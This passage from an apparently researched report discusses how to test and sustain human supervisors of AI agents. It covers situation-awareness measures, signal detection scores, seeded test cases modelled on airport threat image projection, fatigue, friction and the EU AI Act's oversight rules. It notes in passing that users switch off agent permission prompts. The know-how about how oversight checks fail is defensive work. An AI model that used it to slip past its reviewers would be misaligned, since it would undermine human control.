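| Needless escalations per supervisor per hour | A policy that wears people out |
| Share of requests answered in time, on normal days and in surges | A queue too long for the staff |
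| Harmful actions that went ahead per 10,000 actions, from audits and incidents | People who approve what they should stop |
| Share of tasks finished within the rules | A policy that is safe because little gets done |

Combining these into one score would hide the trade-offs between them. The new policy in the example above might score better than the old one, because 292 fewer needless requests could outweigh five or six more harmful actions.

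## How to test supervisors and keep them ready

An escalation policy that passes every test still depends on supervisors who understand the cases it sends them. An employer can measure that understanding by asking them questions, or infer it from how quickly and how well they decide.

### Measuring what a supervisor understands

The best-known way of asking is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The supervisor works in a simulator that freezes at moments she can't predict. The screens go blank, and she answers questions about the scene that cover all three levels of situation awareness. The tester then compares her answers with the simulator's record.

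| Level | Question for a remote assistant | Question for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Where is the nearest pedestrian? | Which files has the agent changed? |
| Understanding | Why has the car stopped? | Why did the agent drop its first approach? |
| Foreseeing | Will the bus arrive before the car clears the lane? | What will stop working if the next command runs? |

The video experiment by Lu and colleagues similarly had people rebuild a traffic scene from memory. But because the screens are blank, the test partly measures memory. A developer who can't name the changed files but can look them up in two seconds may still be able to supervise.

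Live probes avoid this problem because the tester asks questions while the work continues and the screens stay on. In a common version, the supervisor first signals that she is ready for a question and then answers it. The time she takes to signal indicates how busy she is, and the time she takes to answer indicates how easily she can find the answer. But the questions take up attention and can give hints, since a supervisor who is asked about a pedestrian will look for one.

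Neither method is a standard. Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, notes that trials of new systems often require good situation awareness, although testers have no agreed way to measure it. Across 678 results from 77 papers, measures of situation awareness also had only a medium-sized association with performance. In one test, air traffic controllers who were better at answering questions about the future had fewer actions left to do at the end, while those who were better at questions about the present had more. Questions about what will happen next are probably the most useful for supervisors.

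Response time is easier to record, but testers should separate the time before the supervisor opens a request from the time she spends on it. A long wait before she opens it suggests a queue or a missed alert. If she then decides quickly, that may mean skill or carelessness, and testers can tell which only by checking the quality of her decisions on cases with a known right answer.

### Separating skill from caution

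A supervisor who refuses everything catches every dangerous case, so a test needs safe cases as well. Signal detection theory combines the two results into a measure of sensitivity, which is how well she tells dangerous cases from safe ones, and a measure of bias, which is how reluctant she is to refuse:

*sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)*

*bias = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]*

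Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A positive bias means she tends to approve. The table applies the formulas to the average results of two experiments described earlier.

| Reviewers | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases refused | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nearly everything (invented) | 99% | 99% | 0 | −2.3 |
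| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45% | 8% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | 76% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Yan, approving every action | 60% | 6% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

The fullest display made people better at recognising danger and more willing to refuse. Yan's participants recognised danger about as well as people with that display, but they caught less because they were more reluctant to refuse. An employer might change that with clearer instructions or a higher penalty for misses. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

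The formula assumes that dangerous cases vary no more than safe ones. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which this assumption failed. Seventy-one airport screeners inspected bags in two sessions, with threats in either one-eighth or half of the bags. By the usual formula, they were more perceptive when threats were rarer. They were also faster, which makes a real improvement implausible. A version of the formula that allows dangerous cases to vary more fitted the results better.

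If the same adjustment were valid for permission requests, people with the fullest display would score 1.7 and Yan's group 1.5. It may not be valid, so an employer should always report the catch rate and the false refusal rate alongside any combined score.

### Seeded tests at airports

Real bombs are so rare in luggage that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the pictures of about 1 to 4 percent of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, she inspects the bag again without the added image. If not, staff examine the bag further.

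Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the inserted images also found more of the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test.

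Seeded tests can therefore distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how much everyone catches. Scores were higher on the inserted images than in the covert tests, where screeners found 79 percent of the items. We also can't tell from the data whether the inserted images make people better at finding real threats, because every screener saw them. Average scores rose over the four years, but that may be because screeners came to recognise the images.

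The airport's score also left out false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. The software counted rejected bags, but that count didn't measure false alarms because many of the bags broke ordinary rules, such as those on liquids. Some systems insert pictures of whole bags, including harmless ones, and can measure both missed threats and false alarms. An employer could do the same with coding agents by inserting safe commands that look alarming, such as one that deletes a folder the agent created a minute earlier.

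Testing programmes can also decay. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2016 that some American airports had not submitted required test results and that officials didn't systematically look for national trends. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the screening, had found the pass rates from one covert programme unreliable. A failed covert test may not be the screener's fault. A summary of covert tests from September 2015, given at a US House hearing, listed failures in technology and procedures as well as human error.

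### How many seeded cases are enough

If a supervisor catches 16 of 20 seeded cases, her score is 80 percent, but her true catch rate could be much higher or lower. A standard formula for the 95 percent interval is:

*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

where p is the score, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. The interval narrows slowly as the number of cases grows.

| Cases caught | Score | 95% interval |
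|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |
| 320 of 400 | 80% | 76–84% |

Suppose an employer sets a pass mark of 14 out of 20 cases. A supervisor who really catches 80 percent of dangers will fail about 9 percent of the time, and one who catches only 60 percent will pass a quarter of the time. With 200 cases and a pass mark of 140, both errors would be very rare.

Comparing people also takes many cases. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Buser and colleagues consider a reliability of 0.7 enough for comparing groups and recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. At the European airport, a screener needed on average 125 inserted images to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. By the same calculation, 20 images would give a reliability of 0.27, so nearly three-quarters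 of the variation would come from chance.

The required number of images roughly doubled over the four years because screeners' scores became higher and more alike, which made it harder to tell screeners apart. In the last six months, 82 percent of screeners had not seen enough images for a reliability of 0.8.

Most supervisors of agents would take even longer to reach these numbers. Someone who handles 50 requests a day, 2 percent of them seeded, sees one seeded case a day and needs about ten months to see 214, and her skill may change in that time. Pooling cases across supervisors is faster. Twenty supervisors with 20 cases each provide 400, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about four percentage points if the cases are independent. An employer can use that estimate to judge a new display or a shorter shift, but not to identify a weak supervisor.

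### When the test changes the result

Seeding more test cases would produce results sooner, but it would also make dangerous cases more common, and people find more of what they expect to see. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for letters among similar shapes. In some sessions, the researchers added displays that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. In one experiment with 32 students, detection on the ordinary displays rose from 68 to 76 percent, without a detectable increase in false alarms.

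This suggests that seeded tests can improve supervision as well as measure it. But the extra displays doubled the share containing a target, from 20 to 40 percent. Airports insert far fewer, so any benefit there may be much smaller. If an employer seeds heavily for a month and then stops, that month's scores will probably overstate how well people do afterwards.

The benefit was also narrow. When 67 students searched for two letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Supervisors who see only seeded database deletions may get no better at noticing a leaked password.

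Telling people how rare danger is doesn't remove the distortion. The screeners in Buser's experiment knew how many bags would contain threats, yet their willingness to report a threat kept shifting during the first 20 minutes as they got used to the actual rate. A short test in which half the cases are dangerous can therefore compare two displays, but its catch rate doesn't predict the catch rate in ordinary work.

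Supervisors may also recognise a test. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images, and 34 percent of the images looked artificial or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem was far more common with loose items in a tray than with bags.

The effect on scores seems to be small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners inspect the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the surrounding objects were easier to find. The researchers estimate that without those threats, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. A seeded command could be easier to spot than a badly placed gun, for example if it mentions a folder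 the project doesn't have.

Feedback can also mislead screeners. Those who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is harmless when told that a suspicious object isn't one the software inserted. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason. An employer could likewise tell supervisors that tests occur, without saying when, and treat every unexplained alarm as real.

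A seeded request must also be harmless if the supervisor approves it. The software should intercept the approval before anything runs, as it did in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. The software should stop sending tests during a surge, when each one would delay a real request.

### Breaks, rotation and limits on prompts

European airports limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a break or move to another job at the checkpoint. Buser found little evidence that detection gets worse after that time. In her experiment, one group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked for an hour without stopping. Detection didn't decline in either group or differ between them, but the group without breaks reported more distress.

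In a four-month field study, 22 screeners could inspect bags for up to an hour but stop when they felt tired, which they did after 35 minutes on average. Their detection of inserted images fell over a session only when they inspected many bags per minute. They also rejected fewer bags and worked faster as time went on, which looks more like growing reluctance to raise an alarm than failing perception. Because they chose when to stop, the results may understate the decline in people who have to continue.

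Other jobs show different patterns. Doctors reading mammograms mostly got better during a session, according to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, and *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds contradictory evidence on how long people can work without a break. There is therefore no particular reason to choose a fixed limit of 20 minutes for supervisors of agents. Breaks still help because they reduce distress, but a limit based on the number of requests per hour would fit the airport results better than a fixed time limit.

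Rotation is harder to assess because the field study analyzed detection only for people with longer sessions, not for the comparison group that changed jobs every 20 minutes. The two groups reported similar distress, and those with longer sessions felt more engaged, perhaps because they could decide when to stop.

Turan argues for limiting prompts by comparing two automated guards. One sends its reviewer five actions to approve and the other sends hundreds, and the second reviewer approves a malicious action by reflex at around the three-hundredth request. The example is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from a simulation, not a trial in which employers capped prompts. Anthropic's testers did catch less after 50 prompts, although the study compared different people rather than tracking the same people over time.

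An employer could set a provisional limit on the requests each supervisor handles and use pooled seeded tests to see whether catch rates fall before supervisors reach it. Requests above the limit need a fallback, such as review by a colleague or a safe hold. If the software approved them automatically, the limit would make oversight worse.

### Manual work, drills and varied tasks

Briefly doing the agent's job by hand can restore a supervisor's attention. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy (1996) had people monitor automated engine gauges in a flight simulator while they did other tasks. Some took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. When the automation resumed, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

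That result concerns only attention over the next few minutes. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular unaided work to preserve skill over months, which would take a much longer trial to test. If each developer works without agents one day in ten, the team also loses a tenth of the time it would spend supervising agents. An employer could reduce the loss by choosing unaided work that exercises the judgment supervisors need, such as investigating a fault, and leaving routine edits to the agents.

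Takeover drills work best if people can't predict them. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two small groups of airline pilots in a simulator, one with predictable exercises and the other with varied, unpredictable ones. The second group coped better with a later surprise.

A drill for remote assistants could present a dark junction with a police officer directing traffic, and later send 200 similar requests at once to see how soon someone suspends the service. A drill for developers could hand them an agent's work after several hours with a confidently worded summary that is wrong. In both drills, the tester should record when people recognised the problem and when they first acted.

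The evidence for varied tasks is less direct. The mammogram researchers suggest that their readers stayed alert partly because the images were varied and complex, and partly because the readers could take as long as they liked and cared about finding disease. Their study can't separate these explanations. The gauge experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues showed that changes in software's reliability keep people alert. Nobody should make an agent less reliable for that purpose, but seeded cases can add variety more safely.

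### Friction and its costs

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the abilities needed to supervise them, and that both developers and employers should act to prevent this. Their proposals fall into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction | Record your own view first, or answer "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Design of decisions | Limit what agents may do alone, and review related actions together |
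| Monitoring | Plant known errors, and track review times and refusals |
| Training | Work without AI, and learn to notice flagging attention |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shared shifts |
| Design of the role | Choose competent people, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny |

The paper is a position paper and tests none of these proposals. Evidence from elsewhere supports some of them. For example, people rely less on wrong advice when they record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation. Other proposals are new, such as checking whether an agent's writing style changes as its supervisor tires.

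The most obvious objection to friction is that it takes time. A question that takes 20 seconds to answer adds nearly three hours a day if it comes with each of 500 requests, but about three minutes if it comes with only the ten irreversible ones. People may also bypass friction. Many Claude Code users already switch off permission requests, and a developer who finds the questions annoying can run the command herself in another window. Mitchell and colleagues accept that people may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They propose combining friction with changes to the job, so that people aren't penalized for producing less when they review carefully.

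That answer suits companies better than individuals. Mitchell and colleagues, for example, want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A developer working alone can't arrange that, and she needs friction to be rare enough that she won't turn it off.

Planting errors takes fewer resources, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, rotation or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence of fatigue, though. Suppose a supervisor catches 80 percent of planted errors when rested and 50 percent when tired, and is tired a fifth of the time. The chance that she is tired is 38 percent after one miss and 61 percent after two in a row. One miss therefore justifies a break, which is a minor interruption, but not compulsory retraining.

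Monitoring can also backfire. Mitchell and colleagues warn that it is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people adapt to whatever the employer measures. If employers praise long review times, supervisors will leave requests open while they do something else.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues lends this reply some support, because experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects programmers fixed.

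### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable these people to understand what the system can and can't do, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. It must also let them override the system and stop it in a safe state.

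These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A coding agent isn't high-risk just because it writes code, but an agent that ranks job applicants probably would be.

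Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require proof that supervisors perform well. It sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't mention seeded tests. Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't specify how to show that someone meets those requirements.

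A regulator could still decide that "effectively" requires evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking. The first is a checklist, which an auditor would use to check whether the system has a stop button and whether the employer has told supervisors about overreliance. A team could pass this check even if it lets most of the dangerous commands through. The second is to observe whether supervisors detect and correct errors, which requires specialists, costs more, and may need repeating after each change to the system or the staff. Langer and colleagues suggest using the checklist first and testing people when its results aren't clear enough.

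They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and small companies would remain unsure what to do. When they wrote this, standards bodies were still working on the details.

EU aviation security rules go further and tie a screener's permission to work to measured performance. At many airports, screeners who score below a minimum on inserted images must retrain and can't resume screening until they pass an image test, according to a 2022 paper by Riz à Porta and colleagues. The score counts catches but not false alarms, and it may rest on too few images. A version for supervisors of agents could set both a minimum catch rate and a maximum false refusal rate, and require about 200 seeded cases before anyone lost their post over a low score.
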